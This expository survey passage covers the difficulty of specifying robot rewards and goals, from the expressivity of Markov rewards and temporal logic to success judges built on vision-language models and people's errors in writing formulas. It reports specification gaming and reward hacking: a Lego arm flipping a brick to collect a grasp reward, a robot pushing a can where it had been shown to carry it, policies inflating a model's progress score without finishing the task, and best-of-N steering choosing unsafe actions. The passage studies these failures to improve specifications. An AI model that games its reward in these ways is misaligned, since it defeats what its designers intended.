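The relation near(red, blue) applies only to blocks. "Gentle" describes events such as pushes, not blocks, so the designer has to add events to a vocabulary that has only relations between objects. A labelling function that takes a whole transition as input already treats each step as a very short event, which is enough to define "slow". A predicate for the whole push would need a longer stretch of the run as input.

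### Thresholds and the number of features

Adding "slow" introduces a threshold. Speeds of 0.19 and 0.21 m/s get different labels, while 0.01 and 0.19 m/s get the same one.

A designer can reduce this problem by using many thresholds. Suppose the ideal reward is −v at each step, where v is between 0 and 1 m/s. If the designer divides this range into bands of 0.05 m/s and uses the midpoint of each, the reward is wrong by at most 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99, these errors can add up to 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5 over a run. Keeping the total error to 0.1 takes 500 bands. True-or-false predicates can therefore represent matters of degree as closely as the designer likes, but a numeric term can represent them in one line.

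The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of measurements. Gentleness may depend on force and abruptness as well as speed. If their effects interact, dividing each of these three measurements into ten bands gives 1,000 combinations, and six measurements would give a million.

It may also be impossible to choose one threshold for all tasks, so a designer may need a different one for each kind of object and action. Corfield's *Davidson on events* discusses someone who swims the English Channel in 15 hours, which is slow for a crossing but may be fast for a swim. Similarly, 0.2 m/s might be gentle for pushing a wooden block and rough for pushing a full cup.

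Extra features can reveal disagreements between people. In an example from Dong, Yu and Poupart, people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each with a probability of 2/3. A model that cannot distinguish answers 1 and 3 wrongly predicts an even split between them. A model that can distinguish all three still fails, because it would have to score answer 1 above answer 2, answer 2 above answer 3, and answer 3 above answer 1, which is impossible. They prove that richer features reduce the first kind of error but tend to increase the second. On three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. If people disagree about what counts as gentle, a longer list of predicates would not produce one reward that suits everyone.

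### Trade-offs between success and gentleness

Even with the right measurements, a designer has to decide how much success to give up for gentleness. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them.

Many reasonable requests aren't weighted sums. Suppose the owner says, "Be as gentle as possible, provided you succeed at least 95% of the time," and training could produce three policies:

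| Policy | Success rate | Gentleness score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.9 |

The owner prefers A to B because both succeed often enough and A is gentler, and prefers A to C because C doesn't succeed often enough. Let success have a weight of 1 and gentleness a weight of w. A scores higher than B only if 0.96 + 0.5w > 0.99 + 0.4w, which means w > 0.3. A scores higher than C only if 0.96 + 0.5w > 0.94 + 0.9w, which means w < 0.05, so no weight produces both preferences.

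This limit comes from combining everything into one number, so it affects rewards learned from comparisons as well as written ones. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning algorithms assume a single Markov reward. Other algorithms can treat the 95% requirement as a separate constraint. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that a reward function cannot represent goals whose values cannot be compared. An owner who could not say how many failures a gentler touch is worth would have such a goal.

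Carefulness is also hard to specify because it partly depends on what could have happened. A hand that rushes past a glass and just misses it does no damage, but most people would call the movement careless. Skalse and Abate use the term "modal" for tasks in which the reward depends on what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can express this task as an ordinary reward by listing the states from which the agent can return. But no single ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, except in trivial cases.

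### Where a richer logic helps

Temporal logic is still useful despite the same-labels argument. With the same predicates, logic and memory can express some requirements on how a task is done that a Markov reward cannot.

Suppose a robot greets a visitor at the door and again at a desk. It can be calm or lively each time, and its owner accepts either style as long as the robot uses the same one twice. Let c₁ and l₁ be the rewards for being calm or lively at the door, and c₂ and l₂ the rewards at the desk, with any discounting already included. The four possible runs earn:

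- calm, then calm: c₁ + c₂
- lively, then lively: l₁ + l₂
- calm, then lively: c₁ + l₂
- lively, then calm: l₁ + c₂

The two consistent runs have a total return of c₁ + c₂ + l₁ + l₂, and so do the two mixed runs. The consistent runs therefore can't both earn more than both mixed runs. This assumes that the environment's state at the desk contains no record of what happened at the door. A reward machine solves the problem by recording which style the robot used at the door.

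The example adapts one from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task, for an agent on a grid, is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

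They also developed efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, provided the designer knows the environment. They tested one of these algorithms on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

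Using several rewards can also help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can pick it out. For the greetings, one reward could give +1 for being calm at the door and −1 for being calm at the desk, and a second could do the reverse. If the owner requires both totals to be at least 0, only the consistent runs qualify.

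*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives a general condition for when a Markov reward is enough. According to Abel and Ho's summary in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), preferences between policies must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition about how preferences behave over time. In their own comparison of goal languages, Abel and Ho rate first-order logic as no more expressive than Markov reward, and temporal logic as more expressive.

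### Taking each of two routes half the time

Some requests concern how often an agent does something across many runs. Suppose a robot makes one trip per run and can go left or right around a table. Its owner wants it to take each route half the time, perhaps to spread the wear on the floor.

Let f be any rule that assigns a number to a whole run. It could be a temporal logic formula, a reward machine's return or a neural network with access to all the raw data. Let A be the average value of f when the robot goes left, and B the average when it goes right. A robot that goes left with probability p has an expected reward of

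J(p) = pA + (1 − p)B

If A = 10 and B = 8, always going left earns 10 and an even split earns 9. If A = B = 10, every value of p earns 10. The average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so an even split can tie for best but never be strictly best.

The proof covers current methods that maximize an expected reward over trajectories. For example, *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) allows rewards that count how often a run satisfies a specification, and rewards for patterns that finite-state machines cannot recognize. These rewards still assign one number to each run, and the agent maximizes their average.

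The proof depends on the robot making only one choice per run. If a run contains two trips, a formula can reward the robot for taking a different route each time, and a robot with memory can satisfy it by alternating.

A logic that compares separate runs also avoids the limit. Hsu and colleagues use HyperLTL, which extends LTL with statements about several runs at once. One of their examples requires a medic's path to stay out of each burning area until a firefighter's path has reached it.

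Suppose the owner samples two runs of the same robot and gives a reward of 1 if they take different routes. The expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.32 when p = 0.8 and 0 when the robot always takes the same route, so the even split is now strictly best. This holds only if both runs come from the same policy. Hsu and colleagues train a separate policy for each run, so their method could earn the reward by sending one agent left and the other right.

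HyperLTL has the same-labels problem too. If the only predicate is "near", replacing a gentle run with a violent run that has the same trace doesn't change whether a formula holds, however many runs the formula compares.

### Occupancy measures and natural movement

Researchers often describe what a policy does on average with an occupancy measure. It records how much each transition contributes to the policy's behaviour, counting later steps for less:

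m(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

If a robot makes a transition at step 0 with probability 0.5, at step 1 with probability 0.2 and never afterwards, that transition has an occupancy of 0.5 + 0.2γ. The expected return under a Markov reward is the sum, over all transitions, of the occupancies m(s, a, s′) weighted by R(s, a, s′), so it can't favour an even split.

An objective can use the occupancies in other ways. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines imitation as making the squared distance between two policies' occupancies as small as possible. For the two routes, the robot's shares are p and 1 − p and the target shares are both ½, so the squared distance is

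(p − ½)² + (1 − p − ½)² = 2(p − ½)²

This is 0 for an even split and 0.5 for a robot that always takes the same route.

Naturalness may work the same way. People's steps vary, so if natural walking means having the same mixture of steps as recorded walkers, naturalness is a property of the whole distribution of steps. A fixed reward gives the highest score to some particular way of walking, so an agent that always walks that way scores at least as well as one that reproduces the recorded variety.

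Adversarial motion priors avoid this limit because their discriminator keeps training. If the character overuses one kind of step, the discriminator learns to associate that step with the character and lowers the reward for it. A motion prior that stays frozen during training, such as FMP, provides a fixed reward, so the two-routes argument applies to it. The limit may matter little in one short clip, where each movement can look natural, but it matters more to someone who watches a robot for an hour and notices that every step is identical.

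Occupancy measures are limited too, because they leave out the order of events. Suppose one robot flips a coin before every trip to choose its route, while another flips a coin once and then alternates between the routes. Each robot goes left on any given trip with probability ½, so their occupancies are equal, but an observer would soon notice the difference. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) notes that, for this reason, a common class of occupancy-based objectives can't rank all trajectories, though it is good at ranking policies.

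These objectives are also harder to optimize. According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), earlier algorithms with guarantees were limited to environments small enough to list every state and action. The paper extends such algorithms to some larger environments, but estimating occupancies remains difficult when there are many dimensions.

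### Seventeen ways to write an objective

Subramani and colleagues made the most complete comparison, which covers 17 formalisms, or ways of writing an objective. For every ordered pair, they proved whether the first can express everything the second can.

Their definition of "express" is based on how an objective ranks all policies in an environment from best to worst, with ties allowed. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if X can produce every ranking that Y can, in every environment. A weaker definition would require only that the desired policy rank first. Skalse and Abate show that this requirement is too easy to meet, because some Markov reward makes any given deterministic policy optimal, as long as the policy depends only on the current state. For example, a designer who already knew what a gentle robot would do in each state could reward those actions. The ranking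 of imperfect policies also matters because training rarely finds the best policy in practice.

The table lists eight of the formalisms.

| Formalism | Score of a policy | Strength or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Cannot require consistency with an earlier choice that the state does not record |
| Reward machine | The same, with rewards that also depend on memory | Can require consistency, but a tiny change in the policy can change the score only slightly |
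| LTL | Probability that the formula is true | Can separate "never fails" sharply from "almost never fails", but cannot rank three deterministic policies in strict order if the environment is also deterministic |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Ignores differences that appear only early in a run |
| Regularized reward | Markov reward plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices in each state | Can make an even split best |
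| Outer nonlinear reward | Any function of the expected return | Can require a probability of at least 50% without rewarding a higher one |
| Function of trajectories | Expected value of any number assigned to a run | Covers LTL, reward machines and limit average reward, but cannot make an even split strictly best |
| Function of occupancy measures | Any function of the occupancies | Covers all of the above |

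Reward machines, LTL, limit average reward, regularized reward and outer nonlinear reward can each express a ranking that the other four cannot, so none is the best choice for every task.

The formalisms that can express everything most of the others can are probably too hard to optimize in general. One of them combines several reward functions, and it needs a separate one for every possible transition to match the full expressive power of occupancy measures. An environment with 1,000 states and 5 actions would need five million reward functions.

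The results assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot arm with continuous joint angles. They also assume stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. This second restriction leaves out much of the value of reward machines, which normally give the agent a memory. The proofs that one formalism can't express another carry over to agents with memory, but some of the positive results don't. With memory, for example, reward machines can distinguish the alternating robot from the coin-flipping one, while functions of occupancy measures can't.

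Subramani and colleagues also question whether people need anything more expressive than a function of trajectories. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of distributions over them that no such function can express violates an axiom of expected utility theory. Wanting an even split violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either.

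The owner with the worn floor cares about its state after a month, so it is reasonable to treat the whole month as one run and reward that run for even wear. This works when frequency matters because of some later result. It works less well for naturalness if people care about variety itself, although a formula could measure variety directly over a long enough run.

### What would settle the question

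The proofs show that, in principle, the limit on expressing gentleness is in the choice of predicates. A formula about "near" cannot express it, but a formula about speed and force can express at least some of it. Whether a manageable vocabulary can capture what people mean by "gently" is an empirical question, and the same-labels argument suggests a test.

Researchers could show people pairs of runs that have the same labels and ask which is gentler. If people reliably agree, the vocabulary is missing something. Researchers could then add a predicate that separates those runs, search for new pairs and repeat, counting how many predicates they need. To check that the list isn't just fitted to the examples, they would have to test it on new objects and new people, alongside a neural network trained on the same measurements.

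If a short list of predicates predicted people's judgements as well as the network did, the main obstacle would have been the designer's choice of predicates. If every new object required more predicates and thresholds, symbols could still express gentleness in theory, but learning it would be more practical. Zhou and Dragan took a small step towards such a test by comparing hand-picked measurements with a network, but they didn't look for runs that the measurements failed to distinguish.

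Naturalness would need a further test in which people watch many runs instead of two. If every run looks natural on its own, and people can tell robots from recorded humans only after seeing many runs, then no fixed reward for single runs can fully capture what they notice.

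## Does meeting the written goal produce the behaviour people wanted?

Even when the right predicates are available, a designer has to think of using them. Agents learn from the conditions the designer wrote down, and a run can meet all of them in a way nobody wanted.

### Goal states that people would reject

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, describe the problem with three sets of states:

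- S_g contains every state that satisfies the instruction.
- S_g* contains the states in S_g that also satisfy common human preferences.
- S_g⁻ contains the remainder, which satisfy the instruction but which people would reject.

Suppose a robot has to hand someone a pair of scissors. The result belongs to S_g* if the robot offers the scissors handle first, and to S_g⁻ if it offers them point first. Both results earn the same reward if every state in S_g has a reward of 1.

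Many objections concern how the agent reached the goal. A robot that yanks open a cabinet door, for example, may strain the hinge without leaving a visible mark. Guan and colleagues allow the state to include the history of the run, so S_g⁻ can cover such cases.

Published success criteria often omit part of the behaviour people wanted. In *DexUMI* (2025), a robot hand has to put a cube in a cup, and the run counts as a success even if the cup then falls over. In a task from the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, a robot has to pass a block from one arm to the other and place it on a target. According to *WorldFailBench* (2026), the success test checks only the final placement, not the handover.

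### Catching unwanted behaviour on video

Guan and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could spot behaviour in S_g⁻. They collected 175 videos covering 51 household tasks. In most of them, a person moved a grabber tool that resembles a robot's gripper. They made 114 test cases from the videos, each with one video showing the goal reached in an undesirable way, one showing it reached well, and a list of the faults in the first.

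The model was OpenAI's GPT-4V, as of January 2024. It received up to 30 frames from each video and wrote open-ended comments on anything undesirable. In a second round, people told it which of the events it had criticized had not happened, and it revised its comments.

| Measure | First comments | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults that it found (recall) | 69.4% | 62.8% |
| Criticisms that were valid (precision) | 62.2% | 98.0% |
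| Bad videos in which it found fault | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Good videos that it called fault-free | 6.1% | 98.2% |

At first, GPT-4V criticized nearly every video, good or bad. Most of its mistakes were about what had happened. Its 262 criticisms of the bad videos contained 116 references to events that didn't occur. GPT-4 did much better when given written descriptions of the bad videos, identifying the undesirable step in 110 of the 114 cases. The descriptions made this easier by picking out the important events, but the result suggests that the model could often identify what people dislike but had trouble recognizing it in video.

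The 98% precision is a best case, since people supplied perfect corrections. The study also can't show how often trained robots misbehave, because the researchers staged most of the faults.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,301 recordings of real robots from 23 sources for *RoboGrade*. Among the successful runs, 38.9% contained a harmful event (such as a collision or spill), a repeated attempt at some step, or both. Not all of these runs belong in S_g⁻, since few people would reject a run because the robot needed a second try at picking up a spoon.

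In a simulated experiment in the same paper, robots learned to put a named object in a basket by imitating recorded runs. The best group succeeded in 99.2% of tests, but 30.4% of its test runs included at least one harmful event, such as dropping an object, knocking one over or hitting the table.

### Newer models as judges

Models still make many mistakes when judging whether a robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 model-based judges on 2,197 robot attempts. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts.

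Training a judge for one kind of robot can help. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new recordings of a single robot model. But in FailBench, models fine-tuned to detect robot failures generally did worse than general-purpose ones, so success on one robot may not carry over to others.

The RoboGrade tests went beyond success and asked 11 models about harm and retries. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four of them.

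| Model | Task completed | Severity of harm | Number of retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.7% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 84.2% | 51.9% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.1% | 34.2% | 31.0% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first column and 33% in the others, which have three levels each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about more than 93% of the clips without harm or retries, but only 34.1% of those with severe harm or at least three retries. Part of this is due to the test's strict timing rule, which required a model to place each event within about three seconds of the reference time. Claude did so for fewer than half of the events. The reference labels may also contain errors, since GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them and people reviewed only about half.

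GPT-4V mostly reported faults that weren't there, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 mostly missed real ones. The two tests used different videos and questions, so the models may not be the only reason for the difference. False alarms seem easier to fix than missed faults. *RoboGaze* (2026) evaluates computer-generated robot videos with several model-based specialists and a critic that checks their findings. The critic raised accuracy on fault-free clips from 17% to 85%, without the human corrections that GPT-4V needed.

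Some researchers use such judges to train robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score robots' progress from 1 to 5, and none did well on every kind of task. A small model they trained for the purpose ranked first. Progress scores are a poor measure of how a robot completes a task, because any completed task counts as full progress. When a reviewer for RoboGrade ranked successful runs on three tasks, the rankings correlated at only 0.22 with the scores from progress-scoring models.

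A model good enough to review videos can still be a poor source of reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, robots often learned to raise their predicted progress without completing the task.

### The robot that flipped a brick

When an agent satisfies a condition in an unwanted way, the designer may have made one of several mistakes. The goal predicate may be true in situations nobody would call success. The predicate may be right, but the specification may lack a constraint, such as "don't spill anything". Or the agent may satisfy the goal and every constraint but act too roughly, because the specification leaves out how the task should be done.

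A well-known case comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. A simulated arm had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Stacking earned a reward of 1. As hints, the researchers added smaller rewards for earlier stages:

- 0.125 when the fingers were around the first brick
- 0.25 when the arm had grasped the brick, which the program took to be true if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table

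Popov and colleagues assumed that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. But one version of the reward measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) says was on the underside. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised its underside, and received the reward for grasping.

Suppose the arm flips the brick at step 30 of a 150-step run and leaves it there. It receives a reward of 0.25 at each of the remaining 120 steps, or 30 in total. An arm that stacks the brick by step 70 receives 80 from stacking alone. Stacking therefore yields more reward, but flipping is much easier to discover.

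The predicate "grasped" was wrong because it was true of a brick that the arm had flipped but not grasped. Flipping the brick more gently would not have fixed this. The problem came from using "grasped" as a hint, an extra reward for progress towards the final goal. The predicate for that goal, "stacked", did not cause it, since a flipped brick on the table doesn't satisfy "stacked". Hints of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would have given the arm no lasting benefit from flipping, even with the wrong reference point.

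Popov and colleagues also trained an arm without hints. They started its practice runs at random points along the successful runs of an arm that had already learned the task. The new arm learned from the stacking reward alone, in about a million steps.

With another of their rewards, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The reward could fail in this way even if both predicates were correct.

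### Pushing instead of grasping

In the second case, the object ended up in the correct position, but the robot didn't move it the way it had been shown. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) took a robot model trained on demonstrations and trained it further with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One task was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After the extra training, it pushed the can across the table instead. The same thing happened when the robot had to place one object to the left or right of another.

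The training method explains why nothing discouraged this. The robot attempts a task several times, and the program compares each run's reward R with the average for the group:

advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in a run more likely. Suppose two of eight runs in a group succeed by grasping, one succeeds by pushing and five fail. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the push and the two grasps each have an advantage of about 1.29, and each failure has one of about −0.77. If all eight runs succeed, the program discards the group, so the policy never learns to prefer a careful success to a rough one.

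*WorldFailBench* gives the simulator's success test for placing object A to the left of object B. A has to be on the correct side of B, in line with it and between 8 and 20 cm away, and both grippers have to be open. A robot can meet all of these conditions by pushing A into position instead of placing it.

Whether anything went wrong depends on what the user wanted:

- If only the final position matters, the push is fine. Li and colleagues see it this way and call pushing more efficient.
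- If the can might tip over or scratch the table, the specification lacks a constraint, such as "lift the can before moving it".
- If pushing is acceptable but only when the robot does it softly, the specification lacks manner.

One could also argue that "place" means lifting something and setting it down, which would make the goal predicate wrong for that task. Li and colleagues' account of the pushing includes no measurements of force or damage and no opinions from users, so we can't tell from it which reading is right. The walking robot is a clearer case of meeting a goal in the wrong way, because it reached the right speed without using the gait the researchers had prescribed.

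The robot had first learned to grasp from demonstrations, but later training on success alone led it to push instead. This also matters for the view that robots should learn manner from people, because a robot that has learned a gentle touch by imitation could lose it in the same way.

### When an unexpected method is welcome

People who favour goal predicates can argue that an unexpected method is often harmless and sometimes better. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and admit there is no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

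Go, however, is a favourable example because its rules define every legal move and what counts as winning, whereas a household robot has no such rules. A Go player who wants only to win has no reason to reject a surprising victory, so in Guan and colleagues' terms, S_g⁻ is empty.

RoboGrade includes a score that subtracts points for harm and retries. Navasardyan and colleagues compared it with the judgements of people who had watched pairs of robot runs for another project. When those people considered two successful runs equally good, the score matched their judgement only 35% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved retries or minor harm, so the viewers apparently didn't mind many of the imperfections that the score penalizes.

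Extra conditions can also rule out good behaviour. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 defects in the programs that decide whether a robot has succeeded at tasks in three simulated benchmarks. Twenty-one of the defects caused a program to reject runs that followed the instruction. In one task, a robot has to pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The program failed any robot that didn't also bring both bottles to the centre of the table, which the instruction never mentioned.

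### Adding conditions as failures appear

The second part of the reply is that designers can add a condition to exclude an unexpected method if it turns out to be bad. Song and colleagues had a chance to try this with the other 40 defects, in which the programs accepted incomplete runs. One program counted a bottle as shaken when the robot had only lifted it. Another counted a computer mouse as placed on a stand when the gripper was still holding it 21 cm above the stand.

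To find such cases, a language model compared each instruction with the program's code and looked for situations in which the two might conflict. It then recreated those situations in the simulator, and a second model checked the pictures. Song and colleagues repaired the programs by adding missing conditions, removing unnecessary ones and requiring success to last for a full second. They then tested the repaired programs on the situations that had exposed the defects. The repaired programs still accepted 1,233 runs by scripted experts. The repairs changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a robot model's runs.

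This is good evidence that designers can correct goal conditions one by one. It is weaker evidence about how the robot carries out the task, because Song and colleagues compared each run only with its instruction. If the instruction is to shake a bottle, the repaired program need not reject a robot that shakes it violently.

The RoboGrade score comes closer to a written rule for manner. A completed task starts with 5 points, and an incomplete one starts with 4 times the fraction of its steps that the robot achieved. The rule then subtracts:

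- 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm
- 0.5 for one or two retries or 1 for three or more
- 1 if an incomplete task has become impossible to finish without help

A robot that drops a part, causing minor harm, and installs it on the second attempt therefore scores 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.

Two human annotators compared 200 pairs of runs. The rule matched their judgments 80% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. A very short list of conditions therefore came close to human consistency across many tasks. The annotators sometimes preferred the faster of two runs, which the rule couldn't account for because it has no term for speed.

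The rule is short partly because the word "harm" covers so much. GPT-6.1 Sol and the human reviewers had to decide, for each video, whether a bump or spill counted. In the basket experiment, where a program had to detect harm by itself, the researchers defined it as collisions, drops and objects knocked over or moved. That definition suits putting things in baskets, but it would not cover offering someone scissors point first.

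Written conditions also reduced harm without eliminating it. The researchers trained some robots on randomly chosen successful runs and others on the highest-scoring runs. With the least training data, using the highest-scoring runs lowered the share of tests with harm from 40.1% to 31.9%. With the most training data, it lowered the share only from 32.5% to 30.4%.

### Does the list of conditions end?

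Guan and colleagues doubt that designers can ever finish such a list. People can write down all the rules of Go or theorem proving, but the range of household tasks has no limit, so nobody can anticipate everything that might go wrong. Handing over scissors, squeezing bread and moving a spoon from a jar of sauce each require a different condition. With the spoon, for example, the robot should wait for it to stop dripping.

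It wouldn't matter much in practice that a complete list of conditions would be infinite if 20 general ones, about force, spills, sharp edges and so on, prevented nearly all the behaviour that people object to. Guan and colleagues show that faults are varied, but because they chose the faults themselves, their videos can't show how many conditions would cover most of the faults in trained robots' behaviour.

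A stronger reason for doubt is that each new condition changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and the agent adapts its behaviour in response. When a person corrected Eureka's running humanoid, each correction produced a different odd gait. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a list of conditions that is long enough for today's robots may be too short for later ones.

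Searching over more actions can also lead to violations of a condition that the specification already includes. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot generates N possible actions, and a verifier predicts which ones would break a safety constraint. The robot then takes the most promising action among those that the verifier classifies as safe. As N increased, the robot chose unsafe actions more often, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an unsafe action that the verifier misclassifies as safe.

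Researchers could measure whether the list of conditions is converging by training robots on the current specification and showing the successful runs to people who haven't read it. The viewers would point out anything they disliked. The researchers would then sort the complaints into kinds, add conditions, retrain the robots and repeat. Retraining is essential because the robots can't find new loopholes without it.

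A standard statistical estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, gives the chance that the next complaint will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of complaints. If viewers make 500 complaints and 60 kinds appear only once, about 12% of further complaints would be of a new kind. If only 5 kinds appear once in 500 complaints after several rounds of retraining, the figure is about 1%.

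The test should include household tasks that played no part in writing the conditions, because a list that is nearly complete for baskets can be useless for scissors. It should also count the unusual runs that viewers liked but the new conditions would reject. If the share of new complaints fell towards zero on unfamiliar tasks and the conditions rejected few good runs, designers could reasonably keep adding conditions as failures appear. If the share stayed near 12% in every round, they would need a judge that can detect faults nobody has listed, and that detects severe harm far more reliably than the models in RoboGrade did.

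## Can the formulas be written correctly and the predicates detected reliably?

Adding conditions to a specification helps only if people write each condition correctly and a labelling function can detect when it holds. If a designer writes ¬e instead of G ¬e, the formula bans the table edge only at the first step of the run, even if the sensor is perfect. A correct formula will still wrongly penalize the robot if the sensor mistakes a shadow for the edge.

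### Writing and reading temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed study of how people use linear temporal logic (LTL), grew out of a mistake at a research talk. A roboticist introduced the logic incorrectly, and nobody spotted the error, although the audience knew some LTL. Two of the study's researchers were there, and the team set out to learn how common such mistakes are.

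They began with 90 students on a logic course, who wrote questions and answered each other's. They then made the most revealing questions into a test for 57 later students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and another 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The test had three tasks: turning an English sentence into a formula, turning a formula into English, and judging whether a particular run satisfies a formula.

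| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judging one run | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row counts only errors that Greenman and colleagues matched to a specific misconception, so the full error rates may be a little higher. In every group, writing formulas was the hardest task, and it is the one reward designers have to do.

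The most common mistake in writing formulas was misusing "always", usually by leaving it out. This affected 47 of the 285 formulas from the group of 57. For example, the rule that a robot should move slowly whenever it is near a cup is written G(near_cup → slow), where G means "always" and → means "if … then". Without the G, the rule applies only at the first step.

When translating formulas into English, about half of the 57 students also misread "until", thinking that φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens. Someone with that belief would think a robot can satisfy "slow U near" by moving slowly forever without bringing the blocks together.

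Some errors came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" could mean that a blue light is on at some point, or that it is off first and then comes on. Several students chose the second reading when the researchers had meant the first. A robot's owner who knows no logic could make the same kind of mistake.

### Checking what a formula allows

A language model can write the formula instead, as GPT-5.5 did for gaits, but then somebody has to check it. Checking a formula is harder than judging a single run, because the reader has to consider every run the formula permits.

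In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal logic. Each person saw 30 starting positions in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer yes, or answer no for one of two reasons: some permitted plan loses, or no plan can meet the specification.

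On average, people were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but because half of the specifications were valid, answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%.

People leaned towards answering "yes". When a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, so they tended to miss the loopholes that a reinforcement learning agent might find. People familiar with formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy, although people preferred the English.

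The researchers also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable. None had tested the claim on people outside the research team.

A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), *STL*, tested whether people did better if they drew example runs before answering. The 55 participants had only two options, valid or invalid, and chose correctly 65% of the time. Accuracy was 62% for people who drew no runs, 66% for those who drew runs, and 67% for those who also had a program check their runs against the specification. These differences weren't significant, although people took roughly twice as long when they drew runs. Without the program's feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the specification.

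One participant took a better approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. A designer should read a reward in much the same way, since an agent will use any permitted run that earns reward. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such runs and show people a varied set that only just satisfies the formula. Robustness can be used to find these runs, because they have the smallest positive margins.

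These results don't show that people would misjudge every written goal. The formulas in the second study had 43 to 97 symbols, many more than "touch red, then blue, never the edge" needs, and most participants had only just learned the notation. But the winning conditions were much simpler than "be gentle", and people had an exact definition of them.

### Keeping the notation out of sight

People may do better if they never see the formulas. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to describe behaviour of a simulated car, and the system turned their descriptions into formulas in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. The paper reports that the participants could express relevant queries and understand the results.

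Their errors had two main causes. Some people mixed up "behind" and "in front of", which amounts to reversing the objects of a relation. Others ignored constraints on how the car behaved along the way. Many said they understood the system much better after exploring it, so part of the difficulty may decrease with practice.

In another approach, the user accepts or rejects runs and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses the example of a delivery robot. The user accepts a run in which the robot picks something up and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at the same step. The program finds formulas consistent with these answers, then looks for a new run that some of them accept and others reject, and shows it to the user. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining formulas,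 20 answers would narrow a million formulas to one.

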